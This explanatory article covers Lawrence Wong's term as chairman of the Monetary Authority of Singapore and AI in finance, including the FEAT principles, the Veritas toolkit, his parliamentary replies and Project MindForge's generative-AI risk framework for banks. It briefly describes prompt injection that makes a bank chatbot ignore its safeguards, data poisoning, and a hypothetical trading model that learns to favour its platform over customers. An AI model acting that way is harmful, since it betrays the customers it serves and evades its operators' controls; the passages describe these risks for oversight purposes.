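# Lawrence Wong on AI in finance as chairman of the Monetary Authority of Singapore

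## Wong's role at MAS and the AI principles already in place

Lawrence Wong is a Singaporean politician who chaired the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) from 8 July 2023 to 15 May 2024, when he became prime minister. MAS is Singapore's central bank and regulates the country's banks, insurers and markets. Wong was also deputy prime minister and finance minister throughout his term. He became chairman less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, when financial firms were starting to try out generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or other content.

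Financial firms had used older kinds of AI for years. In *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018), the consultancy PwC described leading banks using machine learning in marketing, trading, risk and compliance, and insurers using it for underwriting and claims. MAS published principles for such uses in November 2018, and by the time Wong became chairman, an industry group it led had built a method and software for applying them.

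### What the chairman does

MAS's governing statute dates from 1970. The Law Revision Commission's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Act* (1999), as amended to August 2021, lists four objects in section 4: price stability, a sound financial centre and financial stability, good management of the official foreign reserves, and the growth of Singapore as an internationally competitive financial centre. The second and fourth can conflict, because a regulator that also has to grow the industry has reason both to encourage banks to adopt AI and to restrain them. A 2017 amendment gives soundness and stability priority over growth.

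A board of directors is responsible for MAS's policy and general administration. It has a chairman, whom the president of Singapore appoints on the Cabinet's recommendation, and between four and thirteen other directors. The chairman calls board meetings at least once every three months. The board decides by simple majority, and the chairman has a casting vote if the directors split evenly.

The managing director, a full-time employee who answers to the board, holds day-to-day power and can take any decision that MAS itself can take, subject to the Act. Wong had two managing directors as chairman, Ravi Menon for almost six months and Chia Der Jiun for four and a half. Menon had held the job since 2011 and retired on 1 January 2024, according to the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirements and Appointments* (2023). Chia joined as managing director designate on 1 November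 2023 and took over on the day Menon retired.

Wong sat on the MAS board from June 2011 to August 2016 and returned as deputy chairman on 1 June 2021, according to an MAS announcement reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Appointment Of New Chairman To Monetary Authority Of Singapore Board Of Directors* (2024). He later succeeded Tharman Shanmugaratnam, who had been chairman since May 2011. Wong's term as chairman was due to run until 31 May 2026, according to MAS's announcement in Mondo Visione's *Appointment Of New Chairman And Deputy Chairman To Monetary Authority Of Singapore* (2023). He left early because he became prime minister, and his deputy, the trade minister Gan Kim Yong, replaced him. Gan (2026) was still chairman when he delivered *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* in November 2026, and Chia (2026) was still managing director when delivering *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026*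 that July.

Wong was not on the MAS board when it issued its AI principles in November 2018. Tharman was chairman, and Menon announced the principles at the Singapore FinTech Festival, as reported in Connected to India's *Singapore introduces world’s first FEAT principles to promote responsible use of AI*. Wong has a somewhat stronger claim to some credit for the later work of turning the principles into a method, because he was deputy chairman when much of it came out, but MAS staff and outside firms did that work.

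Wong is personally responsible for what he said in his own name, in speeches and in replies to questions, and shares responsibility with the rest of the board for the policy MAS followed while he was chairman. He may have had more influence than a casting vote suggests, because he was finance minister and the expected next prime minister, but that is an inference. Outsiders have little means of checking it, since section 14A of the Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, for current or former directors to disclose information gained in the job without authority.

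### The FEAT principles of 2018

The principles are called FEAT, for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. MAS wrote them with a committee of senior people from the industry. Its co-chairs were David Hardoon, then MAS's chief data officer, and Hsieh Fu Hua, co-founder of PrimePartners, according to the MAS release in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use* (2018). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Meet FEAT* (2018), believed they were the first such guidelines from any central bank or financial regulator.

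The FEAT principles cover "artificial intelligence and data analytics" (AIDA), which the FEAT documents define as technology that assists or replaces human decision-making. They focus on decisions about customers, such as who gets a loan, what a policy costs and which payment looks like fraud. The fourteen principles fall into four groups. The table paraphrases them as reprinted in *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from the Financial Inclusion Global Initiative (FIGI).

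| Group | Number | What firms should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4 | Avoid systematic disadvantage to people or groups unless they can justify it; justify any use of personal attributes as inputs; review data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias; check that models behave as intended |
| Ethics | 2 | Keep AI use in line with the firm's own ethical standards; hold AI-driven decisions to at least the standard for human ones |
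| Accountability | 5 | Get internal approval for AI use; answer for bought-in models as well as home-made ones; keep management and the board aware; let customers query, appeal and seek review of decisions; take verified new information from customers into account in a review |
| Transparency | 3 | Tell customers that the firm uses AI; explain on request what data went into a decision and how it affected the result; explain on request what the decision may mean for the customer |

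Some of these principles are more demanding than others. The two on ethics mostly refer a firm back to standards it already has. The principle on bought-in models is stricter. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model from a vendor is as accountable for it as for one its own staff wrote. This principle became more important with generative AI, because banks usually buy the underlying model from a technology company. Explanations to customers could also be costly. PwC thought that providing them in full would require significant changes to the systems customers use, and possibly to the models themselves.

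None of the fourteen principles is legally binding. MAS called the document guidance and, as quoted by PwC, asked firms to consider the principles "when assessing existing or developing new internal frameworks" for governing AI. Firms can also do more or less depending on what is at stake in a decision. PwC thought MAS did not intend the principles to be prescriptive, though they might serve as a rough blueprint for later regulation. MAS chose not to use its stronger powers, such as issuing directions to financial institutions under section 27 of its Act. Banks still have reason to take the guidance seriously because MAS supervises them.

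That legal status had not changed when Wong became chairman, nor when he left. In October 2026, MAS added guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, which take effect from October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). When MAS released the draft in November 2025, it meant the guidelines to complement FEAT, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie in *Singapore*.

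### One principle applied to a bank loan

To illustrate the first fairness principle, on systematic disadvantage, suppose a bank uses a model to decide which applicants get a personal loan. A thousand people apply from each of two groups, such as younger and older applicants, and someone knows in advance who would repay. These figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
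| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 720 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
| Would default, and the model approves | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All approvals | 760 (76%) | 620 (62%) |

Group B's overall approval rate is 14 percentage points lower. But a person who would repay has the same 90% chance of a loan in either group, so neither group is at a disadvantage on that measure. Statisticians have proposed many such measures, and they often disagree. The FEAT principles do not specify which one a bank should use. *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, a case study by Gradient Institute, an Australian research group that helped write the assessment method for FEAT, says more generally that the fairness principles look simple but contain questions with no single uncontested answer.

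If the bank settles on approval rates and finds the gap, it can still keep the model if it can justify the difference, most obviously on the grounds that more people in group B would default. PwC noted that the principles set no criteria for "justified", so the bank has to write its own.

The strength of the justification depends on the data. A bank sees repayment only from people it has lent to. If its loan officers used to turn away most applicants from group B, it has few records on that group, those records come from an unusual selection of people, and the estimate that only 600 would repay could be badly wrong. The third fairness principle, that data and models be regularly reviewed for accuracy and unintentional bias, applies here. The second also applies if the model uses age itself as an input, because the bank then needs to justify using a personal attribute at all.

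Under the principles, a rejected applicant should also be able to ask about the decision and appeal it. If she sends in verified information that the model lacked, such as proof of a new salary, the bank should take it into account. PwC suggested that banks add simple simulation tools or clear explanations to their online lending pages. It also complained that MAS offered very little guidance on how to design an appeal channel or how detailed a review should be.

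### Veritas: from principles to a checklist

To address this vagueness, MAS convened an industry project called Veritas after publishing the principles. Gradient Institute and the AI firm Element AI spent 2020 working with the consultancy EY, the banks HSBC and UOB, and an innovation unit of the insurer IAG on the first part, a method for assessing fairness. They tried the method on case studies in credit scoring and customer marketing.

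IR Global's *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* describes the method's five steps. They cover the system's objectives and context, its data and models, the measurement of disadvantage, the justification for using personal attributes, and the monitoring of the system in use. For the loan model, the bank would first write down what the model is for, who could lose out from it and what fairness would mean. This commits the bank to a measure before it sees the results, which makes it harder to choose one afterwards because it makes the model look fair.

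Veritas extended this to the other three groups of principles in February 2022. The consortium, which by then had 27 members, published five white papers, including a FEAT checklist for firms to work through while they develop a system, as Mondo Visione (2022) reported from the MAS release. The timing matters because a question about personal attributes is easy to answer while the team is still choosing inputs and hard once the model is running. The team can best check for gaps in the repayment records while preparing the data, and compare approval rates during testing. Appeals and monitoring need attention from launch for as long as the bank uses the model.

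The checklist gives a bank a written record of its choices and reasons, not a pass mark. The bank's managers or a supervisor can then challenge that record, which is useful, but a bank with a weak justification can still complete every item. Gradient Institute described the fairness assessments as voluntary and hoped that firms would begin to publish some of them so that outsiders could judge. It co-authored the method and had an interest in its wider use, which makes its frankness about the open questions more credible.

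### The toolkit of June 2023

The white papers came with software called the Veritas toolkit, whose first version, from February 2022, dealt only with fairness. It calculates fairness measures automatically and can plug into a firm's own IT systems, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners in *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI* (2022). In the loan example, the toolkit would do the counting in the second table, but the bank would still have to choose the measure and defend the gap.

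Version 2.0 of the toolkit came out on 26 June 2023, twelve days before Wong became chairman, when the consortium had 31 members. *Monetary Authority Of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Releases Toolkit For Responsible Use* (2023), the MAS release published by Mondo Visione, describes an improved fairness method and new methods for ethics, accountability and transparency. The code is open source, so any firm can inspect it and use it for free. Accenture and Bank of China were the main developers, and BNY Mellon, DBS, OCBC and UOB helped with pilot testing. MAS had also worked with the software companies IBM and SAS to build the toolkit into products they sell to financial firms. The official quoted in the release is Sopnendu Mohanty, MAS's chief fintech officer.

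Seven financial institutions also tried fitting the Veritas method into their existing internal governance, and the consortium published the organisational lessons they learned. The institutions wanted one framework for all the countries they work in, with closer scrutiny of riskier uses, and saw a need to train staff. MAS's announcement doesn't say how many models they assessed, or whether any bank changed or dropped a model because of it. There is therefore good evidence that large banks could use the method, but much less evidence that it led to fairer decisions for customers.

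Two further test cases came from outside banking. The reinsurer Swiss Re assessed the transparency of a predictive model for underwriting, and Google applied the FEAT methods to its fraud detection system for Google Pay in India. Both systems make a prediction about a customer or a payment, which is the kind of AI that FEAT was written for in 2018. MAS and the industry set up a separate effort, Project MindForge, for generative AI.

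## What Wong said about AI in finance

Wong said little on the record about AI in finance during his ten months as chairman. He discussed it mainly in two written replies to members of parliament and a few minutes of a speech to insurers, and mentioned it in talks on wider subjects.

The replies to members' questions are the most specific part of what Wong said, but probably the least personal. Members address such questions to the prime minister, and the chairman answers for MAS, very likely from a staff draft. When members asked about outages at two large banks in October 2023, Alvin Tan, a junior minister on the MAS board, answered on Wong's behalf. Wong's on-stage interview at a Milken Institute conference in September 2023 is better evidence of his own views, though he talked mostly about AI in general.

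### Trading platforms

On 2 August 2023, less than four weeks into Wong's term, the MP Tan Wu Meng asked about two risks from AI on trading platforms. One was herding, in which many market participants make the same decision at once because their models or data are similar. The other was a conflict of interest, in which a platform's AI weighs the platform's interests alongside the customer's, perhaps without the customer knowing.

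To see how herding works, suppose twenty firms trade the same share using models trained on much the same price history. Bad news pushes the price down 2%, and every model treats the fall as a signal to sell. Their selling pushes the price down further, which strengthens the signal. Human traders herd too, but models can do it in seconds. Each model may look sensible on its own, so a supervisor who checks one firm at a time could miss the problem.

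In *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Wong called the herding risk "low" because firms in Singapore were "still at a nascent stage of using AI models for decision-making". Few models can sell at the same time if few firms let them make decisions, but Wong gave no figures on how many firms did. PwC had described leading banks using machine learning in trading in 2018, which fits his answer only if those models mostly advised people or if Singapore's firms lagged behind. Wong presented the low rating as a current assessment and said MAS would keep monitoring the risk, so the rating might not hold as adoption grew.

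Wong answered that the existing rules on conflicts of interest already applied. MAS requires the firms it regulates to have controls that avoid or mitigate conflicts with their customers, an approach he called "technology-neutral". If a firm sends a customer's order to a venue that pays it a fee, it has to manage that conflict whether a broker or a model chose the venue. MAS therefore doesn't need a new rule for each new technology.

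It is harder, though, to detect when an AI model favours the firm than when a broker does, because an investigator can question the broker. A model trained to raise revenue might also learn to favour the platform without anyone having told it to, a case Wong did not discuss. He cited the FEAT principles, which he said "require" firms using AI to treat customers no less fairly than the business, but "require" is too strong because MAS issued the principles as guidance. He also said that firms must give customers transparent information about products and services, but did not say whether a platform must tell customers that its AI also takes the platform's interests into account.

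### Catching fraud and supervising firms

Wong asked banks to use more AI before he became chairman. In December 2021 scammers posing as the bank OCBC tricked 790 of its customers out of S$13.7 million. Wong addressed parliament about the scam as deputy chairman. The Star's *Singapore urges banks to step up security after scams, glitches* (2022) gives the date as 15 February 2022.

Most banks had fixed rules for spotting fraud, such as flagging a large transfer to a new recipient. According to the text published by Finextra, Wong said MAS would expect banks to develop more versatile algorithms that used AI and machine learning. This was arguably his firmest statement to banks about AI. The algorithms would combine the customer's profile and vulnerabilities with past transactions, account activity and the identity of the phone. He also wanted banks to block suspicious payments at once and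 release them only when the customer confirmed them. He warned that fraud monitoring was not "a silver bullet" and could not catch every scam.

As chairman, he described how MAS used AI itself. The MP Desmond Choo had asked what MAS did with AI in supervision, whether it had worked and what its long-term role would be. Wong, in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), answered on 3 October that MAS gives more of its attention to riskier firms and that AI helps it find them. He described these uses:

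- **Market manipulation.** MAS trained a machine learning model on traits chosen by human experts. The model analyses trading data, and enforcement officers use the results to decide which possible cases of collusion or manipulation to investigate first.
- **Mis-selling.** Another tool picks out financial advisers who may be more likely to sell customers unsuitable investments or insurance. Firms with more of these advisers get closer supervision.
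- **Reading.** Language-processing software goes through firms' reports and flags issues for supervisors, who used to search the text by hand. It also scans social media, news and industry analysis.
- **Suspicious networks.** MAS looks for groups of linked transactions that may point to money laundering or terrorism financing, then warns the firms involved and assesses their controls. Wong listed this separately from AI, as "advanced data analytics", and said machine learning could make it more effective.

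In all these cases the software flags where staff should look, and the staff decide what to do. A false alarm mostly wastes an officer's time, but a miss is more serious because misconduct may go on without anyone at MAS examining it.

The ranking of advisers also depends on whether MAS uses the number or the percentage flagged at each firm. Suppose the tool flags 60 of 2,000 advisers at a large insurer (3%) and 30 of 100 at a small brokerage (30%). Wong's description suggests MAS goes by number, so it would look at the insurer first, despite the brokerage's higher rate. That may still be the right order, since the insurer's flagged advisers probably serve more customers. Wong didn't say whether MAS adjusts for firm size.

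Wong said the tools had produced "meaningful results" but gave no number of cases found, hours saved or false alarms. He said MAS would keep exploring new technologies over the long term, including generative AI. He did not say whether MAS tests its own models against the FEAT principles, which would be a fair question about a tool that scores individual advisers.

### The speech to insurers

Wong's fullest statement on AI in finance was his keynote to the Global Insurance Forum in Singapore on 7 November 2023. He had been chairman of MAS for four months, but the copy republished on the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) website calls him deputy chairman. Asia Insurance Review's *Transition, Technology and Talent to accelerate the value of insurance* (2023), published the next day, correctly calls him chairman.

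*Transition, technology and talent to accelerate the value of insurance* (2023) mainly covers climate finance, AI and the shortage of insurance staff. In it, Wong told insurers that generative AI had few high-impact uses so far. He expected hype, then disappointment, then better uses as the technology matured, because people tend to overestimate a new technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. He had "no doubt" that the models would improve and would transform finance and insurance. The forecast is fairly safe because he put no dates on it, but it gave insurers a reason to keep going if their first trials failed.

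He also said the industry would have to consider how to give AI systems "human context and human values". He didn't explain what that would involve. In insurance, it could mean a claims model that recognises when a customer missed a deadline because she was in hospital, or limits on which personal data an insurer uses to set a price. The FEAT principles deal more with the second of these.

Wong said MAS was helping to develop a governance framework for responsible AI and had launched Project MindForge to test uses of generative AI against a risk framework. He hoped insurers would join as the project developed. MAS was also working with the industry, training providers and colleges on courses in AI and data analytics for financial staff. Some insurers had already used MAS grants to improve how customers make claims and to detect fraudulent ones.

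### The 1% argument

In the same speech, Wong explained why guardrails were necessary. He said a generative AI model may fail only 1% of the time, but the damage could be widespread "if the model is fully trusted in the wrong scenario". The condition matters because the harm from a given error rate depends on what the model is used for.

Suppose a bank uses a model to write 100,000 summaries of internal documents, and 1% of them, or 1,000, contain a mistake. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the staff who read them know the subject and notice 900 of the mistakes, the other 100 may cause some confusion, but nobody loses money unless a summary is used to make a decision, such as whether to approve a loan.

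Now suppose an insurer lets a model decide 100,000 claims, and it also gets 1% of them wrong.

| Model's decision | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the claim | 89,500 | 500 | 90,000 |
| Refuse the claim | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| All claims | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

If the average claim is S$5,000, the insurer wrongly withholds S$2.5 million from 500 customers and wrongly pays out another S$2.5 million. Refusals are also wrong more often than the 1% figure suggests. Of the 10,000 customers the model turns down, 500, or 5%, should have been paid.

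One guardrail could be to have a person review every refusal. At 15 minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, compared with 25,000 hours to review every claim. If reviewers catch four in five of the wrong refusals, the number of customers wrongly refused would fall from 500 to 100. The insurer would still pay for the wrong payments, and it can decide for itself whether checking those is worth the money.

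The pattern of the errors also matters. If the 1,000 mistakes are scattered at random, customers and staff will probably report some of them as odd cases. If they all come from one misread clause, they affect the same kind of policyholder, and every insurer that uses the same model may repeat them. Five insurers of this size would make 5,000 wrong decisions for the same reason. This resembles the herding problem, except that the models make the same mistake about customers instead of the same trade.

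Wong's argument doesn't compare the model with people. If human assessors got 3% of claims wrong, the model would cut the errors from 3,000 to 1,000, and refusing to use it would hurt customers. FEAT holds AI-driven decisions to a human standard, which is a more useful test than whether a model ever fails. Still, people's mistakes are less likely to repeat identically across a whole industry, so a lower error rate doesn't settle whether to use the model.

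The claims example has become less hypothetical since 2023. Chia, MAS's managing director, has said that firms are beginning to use autonomous agents to handle standard insurance claims from start to finish and to process credit applications up to approval, according to Entrepreneur's *Monetary Authority of Singapore MD On Fostering Responsible AI Adoption*.

### What he concluded about rules

Wong used the 1% argument at least three times in 2023 and drew a somewhat different conclusion each time. In the earliest known version, from the Milken interview on 13 September (*DPM Lawrence Wong at the Milken Institute Asia Summit 2023*), he said that a system that was right 99% of the time could still cause deaths or a huge financial loss, depending on its use, and added, "So clearly you need regulations." He spoke of guardrails to the insurers in November. On 4 December, when he launched Singapore's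 second national AI strategy, he repeated the argument and then warned against strict regulation at that stage.

These positions are only loosely compatible. At Milken, Wong wanted developers and owners of AI systems to make sure their products met "a certain reasonable threshold of safety" before the public could use them, backed by monitoring and regulation. In December, in *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy* (2023), he objected to making AI "prove" it would cause no harm before it could be licensed, because that would choke off innovation. The claims model above, with its 500 wrong refusals, would fail such a test even if it did better than people, but it might well meet a reasonable threshold. Wong never said where the threshold should be or who would check it, and he was arguing against about the strictest licence anyone could propose.

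His reasons for holding back were that AI has so many possible uses that regulators can't predict them all, and that nobody yet knew which were best. But he did not want to leave companies alone. Governments had mostly done that with social media, he said, and now everyone was "paying the price". Singapore would instead put guardrails in place against systemic risks and set up regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under supervision and with some rules relaxed.

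At Milken, Wong compared AI with financial stability. Macroprudential rules protect the whole financial system rather than any one bank, and international bodies such as the Financial Stability Board work on them. Wong suggested that governments think about "techno Prudential" risk in the same way, limiting global dangers from AI without holding back innovation. The comparison fits well when many banks depend on one model. It is weaker on measurement, because regulators can set a minimum capital ratio for banks but AI safety has no agreed equivalent. Wong thought the rules should be global but expected countries to settle for "second best solutions" while they competed for leadership in AI.

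In his remark about developers and owners, Wong was speaking about AI across the economy and didn't say how a bank and its supplier should divide responsibility. The question matters to banks because FEAT makes them accountable for models they buy, and MAS generally doesn't supervise the technology companies that build those models.

### The FinTech Festival and the grants

Wong's best-known venue for speaking about financial technology was the Singapore FinTech Festival, an annual event that MAS helps to organise. He gave the opening address on 2 November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT was released. He was still deputy chairman, as the BIS copy of his *Opening address* (2022) states.

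Wong's speech, *DPM Lawrence Wong at the Singapore FinTech Festival 2022*, was mostly about payments, digital assets, small businesses and sustainability. He mentioned AI once, in a list of priorities for a new round of technology grants worth S$150 million over three years. MAS may have started the confusion about his title. It said that its chairman announced the scheme at the festival, in a footnote to its release on the terms of the grants (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Commits Up To S$150 Million For Technology*, 2023). Wong was chairman when the release came out in August 2023, but not when he gave the speech. Fintech News Singapore repeated the title in *MAS Commits S$150 Million to Boost Financial Innovation in Singapore*.

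The 2023 Singapore FinTech Festival, held from 14 to 17 November, had AI as its central theme. The organisers' announcement, Mondo Visione's *Singapore FinTech Festival 2023 To Focus On Promise And Pitfalls Of AI* (2023), lists the heads of the IMF and the World Bank and Tharman, by then president of Singapore, as headline speakers, but not Wong. He was acting prime minister that week while Lee Hsien Loong was in the United States, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM Lee Hsien Loong to visit the United States of America* (2023). Wong visited the exhibition on the last day, according to *Exploring the Future of Finance* by Constellar, the festival's co-organiser, but there is no known speech by him at the festival.

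The grants may have mattered more to banks than the speech did. Under the two earlier rounds, which Wong summarised in 2022, MAS had committed over S$300 million to roughly 1,500 projects, or about S$200,000 each. The third round, which ran from August 2023 to March 2026, paid up to half the qualifying costs of corporate innovation centres, with a limit of S$2 million per project. MAS said its support for AI and data analytics would focus on getting smaller financial firms to adopt them, but it did not say how much of the money would go to AI.

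MAS published those terms on 7 August 2023, five days after Wong told parliament that herding risk was low because firms were only starting to use AI. MAS was therefore paying for more AI adoption, when limited adoption was Wong's reason for judging the risk low. The conflict was probably small, since smaller firms are unlikely to move markets and most uses of AI have nothing to do with trading. But it meant MAS couldn't treat the August judgement as permanent. In July 2024, two months after Wong left, MAS added S$100 million to the scheme for quantum computing and AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS commits up to S$100 million to support quantum and AI capabilities* (2024).

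Wong controlled much larger sums as finance minister. In his 2024 Budget speech, reproduced in the Ministry of Finance's *Pursuing Better Growth And Jobs*, he added S$2 billion to the Financial Sector Development Fund, which pays for the MAS grants. He mentioned fintech and green finance as uses for the money, but not AI. In the same speech, he promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI chips, talent and industry development, without mentioning finance. He brought AI and finance together only after leaving MAS, in the 2026 Budget he delivered as prime minister and finance minister. It made finance one of four sectors for national "AI Missions", according to Entrepreneur's *Singapore Bets Big on AI in 2026 Budget, Finance Named Key Sector*.

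## Project MindForge and its risk framework for generative AI in banks

Heng Swee Keat, then a deputy prime minister of Singapore alongside Wong, announced Project MindForge in Zurich on 26 June 2023, in a speech published as *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Point Zero Forum 2023*. Wong became chairman of MAS twelve days later, and most of the project's first phase took place under him.

MAS announced the end of that phase on 15 November 2023, in a release reprinted as Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop Generative AI Risk Framework* (2023). *MAS Project MindForge*, a note by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, wrongly gives the date as 13 November 2025. MAS published only an executive summary that day and promised the full white paper for January 2024. The paper, the MindForge Consortium's *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks*, came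 out in May 2024, according to Fintech News Singapore and the law firm Linklaters. Neither gives the day, so it is unclear whether Wong, who left MAS on 15 May, was still chairman.

### Who wrote the white paper

The consortium consisted of six banks (Citi, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Standard Chartered and UOB), three technology partners (Accenture, Google and Microsoft), the Association of Banks in Singapore and MAS. Sopnendu Mohanty, MAS's chief fintech officer, sponsored the project, and two other MAS officials directed and led it. But in his foreword to the paper, Mohanty called it "a private sector perspective", so it doesn't set out what MAS expects of banks.

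Some members had a commercial interest in the adoption of generative AI. Google and Microsoft supply foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which generative AI applications run, and Accenture helps companies use them. The paper's main figure for the benefits, a possible 30% rise in the productivity of bank staff by 2028, comes from Accenture's research.

The consortium was more cautious about the technology's risks, writing that nobody yet fully knew what they were or how to control them. Most financial institutions were keeping to internal, low-risk uses, which fits what Wong told insurers in November 2023 about the lack of high-impact uses.

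### Seven kinds of risk

The MindForge Consortium sorted the risks into seven groups it called dimensions. The table gives one risk from each. The crypto and advertising examples come from the consortium, and the others are illustrations.

| Dimension | One of its risks | What could happen at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | Biased training data | A model trained on web pages that stereotype a nationality repeats the stereotype when it describes a customer |
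| Ethics and impact | Dark patterns | A marketing message manipulates a customer into taking a loan she doesn't understand |
| Accountability and governance | Lack of third-party accountability | A supplier changes its model and the bank has no say |
| Transparency and explainability | Data of unclear origin | An adviser can't tell whether a tip to buy crypto assets reflects the client's stated wishes or articles she liked on social media |
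| Legal and regulatory | Infringement of intellectual property | An AI-generated picture in an advertising campaign copies a photographer's work |
| Monitoring and stability | Hallucination, or made-up output | A chatbot quotes a fee waiver that the bank doesn't offer |
| Cyber and data security | Prompt injection | An attacker words a question so that the chatbot ignores its safeguards |

The appendix defines 40 risks under these headings. Fifteen come under the four headings that match FEAT, and 25 under the other three, including ten on stability. This suggests that much of the subject lay outside the 2018 principles, though the count is only a rough guide because it ignores severity and some risks belong under several headings. For example, a hallucination about a customer could be unfair or libellous as well as wrong.

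The consortium also assigned each risk to one or more of five stages in a system's life: design, data collection, choosing or building the model, deployment and monitoring, and everyday use. Veritas had used a similar sequence, but the new version gives more weight to choosing a ready-made model. It also treats everyday use as a separate stage, because some problems appear only when people start typing questions. The last two stages form a loop, as the bank uses what it learns from everyday use to adjust the system.

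One of the consortium's sample cases is an assistant that looks up answers for customer service staff and logs their calls. At the data stage, the bank has to consider poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data. Data leaks are a concern at deployment, and hallucinations are a concern when the assistant is in use. The consortium rated the potential impact as medium, because customers would suffer only if the staff failed to catch a bad answer.

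That safeguard takes time, and the consortium warned elsewhere that checking most outputs could cancel out the productivity gain. Suppose an officer spends three minutes of a call looking things up, and the assistant cuts this to one. If she then needs 90 seconds to check the answer, the bank saves only 30 seconds.

### Whether the FEAT principles still fit

The consortium tested the fourteen FEAT principles against these risks and judged them sufficient overall. It wanted to extend only the first principle, which covers systematic disadvantage from AI-driven decisions. A generative model's design and training data can put people at a disadvantage before the model makes any decision, so the consortium wanted the principle to cover the system's whole life cycle.

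Its comments on individual principles are less reassuring. The consortium thought the principles on regular review were "conceptually adequate but may not be practically effective", partly because banks lack access to a supplier's training data and would struggle to review so much of it anyway. It also doubted that banks could easily hold generative AI to the same ethical standards as people. A loan officer can document the reasons for a decision, but a bank may be unable to find out why a model produced a particular answer. "Sufficient" therefore seems to mean that the principles set the right requirements, even if banks may not be able to meet them.

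The Veritas toolkit could not assess the fairness of generative AI, and the consortium thought it was too early to require minimum accuracy standards for methods of explaining a model's output. But it found the Veritas framework for ethics and accountability usable, because that framework mostly helps a firm turn its values into specific commitments and doesn't depend on the type of model.

The consortium recommended adding three subjects to FEAT:

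- **Intellectual property and privacy.** It can be unclear who owns the training data or the output, and the data may include personal information. The consortium thought these questions needed guidance for the whole economy, not just for finance.
- **Monitoring and stability.** This covers hallucination, poor data and models that get worse over time. Some of it applies to older AI as well.
- **Cyber and data security.** FEAT is about how AI-driven outcomes affect people, so it doesn't explicitly deal with attacks on the AI system.

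FEAT's scope also posed two problems. The principles cover only technology that assists or replaces human decision-making, so they might not apply to a system that writes advertising slogans, which does neither, at least not directly. MAS could fix this with a new definition. The harder problem is that FEAT addresses financial firms and gives no role to the companies that supply their models. The consortium suggested defining such a role, for example "AIDA provider".

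### Answering for a model the bank can't inspect

Under FEAT, a bank is accountable for the models it buys, but with generative AI the supplier usually chooses the training data, what to filter out and how much people supervise the process. If something goes wrong after the bank rolls the model out to staff or customers, the bank first has to work out whether the cause was the model, the user's instructions or both. If it was the model, the bank may have no way to correct it.

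The consortium described three ways for a bank to obtain a generative AI model, which it called buy, boost and build. Buying access to a finished model is quickest but gives the bank no say over the training data. Boosting means training an existing model further on the bank's own material, which gives more control but takes more expertise and computing power. Building a model from scratch gives the most control and costs the most. The consortium expected nearly all purchases of generative AI systems to involve third parties for the foreseeable future.

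The consortium also wrote that a bank held accountable for a model must be able to control, validate and explain it. Applied strictly, that would rule out most models a bank can buy, but the consortium's practical advice was milder. It said banks should question suppliers about their data and, if the answers are poor, consider asking for contractual warranties on accuracy and bias. Contracts should also set out each party's responsibilities and require suppliers to share the information banks need.

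This works better for a bank with bargaining power than for a small firm buying a standard product. The proposed "AIDA provider" role would do little to change that. The consortium presented the role mainly as a way to clarify what banks should put in their contracts, including access for regulators. It did not propose that MAS supervise suppliers directly, perhaps partly because two large suppliers helped to write the paper.

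There is still a good case for leaving the main responsibility with the bank. The bank decides whether to use a model for internal summaries or for loan decisions, and that choice largely determines how much harm an error can do. Customers also deal with the bank and may not know which company supplied the model. Holding the bank accountable can give it a reason to keep a poorly understood model away from important decisions, although it can't provide the bank with information that the supplier withholds.

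### Explaining a loan refusal

One use the MindForge Consortium listed is a system that tells customers why the bank turned them down. The consortium did not work through this example, but its framework is easy to apply to it. The figures below are invented.

Suppose a bank uses an ordinary credit model to screen loans, and the model rejects an applicant because her debt repayments take up 60% of her income, above the bank's limit of 50%. The bank records this reason, then uses a generative model to write her a letter based on the record and its lending policy. The letter is polite and plausible, but it wrongly says the bank refused her because she had not been in her job long enough. So she waits a year and applies again with the same debts.

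| Stage | What the bank should check | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The model may explain the decision but not make or change it, and someone senior is responsible for the letters | Accountability |
| | The letter doesn't push her towards a more expensive loan | Ethics |
| Data | The lending policy is current, and the bank may use her personal data for this purpose | Legal |
| Choosing the model | On past refusals with known reasons, the model explains equally well for different groups of customers | Fairness |
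| Deployment | The letter says that AI wrote it and how to reach a person | Transparency |
| | Her financial details don't leak to other users or the supplier | Security |
| Use | The reason in each letter matches the recorded one | Stability |

The last check would have caught the mistake. It is fairly easy to run, because software can compare the two reasons before the letter goes out, and it works even if the bank knows nothing about how the supplier built the model.

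But it works only because a separate model made the decision and left a record. If the generative model had also decided on the loan, its stated reason would just be more generated text, and the bank would have nothing reliable to compare the letter with. The consortium also said that a bank may be able to explain a decision based on its own data but may struggle to explain how a foundation model reached a result. For now, it would be safer to use such models to describe credit decisions than to make them.

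The FEAT principles on explanations and appeals cover the refusal itself, but it is less clear whether they cover the letter explaining it, since the letter doesn't decide anything. Yet if the letter gives the wrong reason, it can make the appeal useless, because the applicant would send proof of her employment history when she needed to show that she had paid off a debt.

### What the compliance experiment measured

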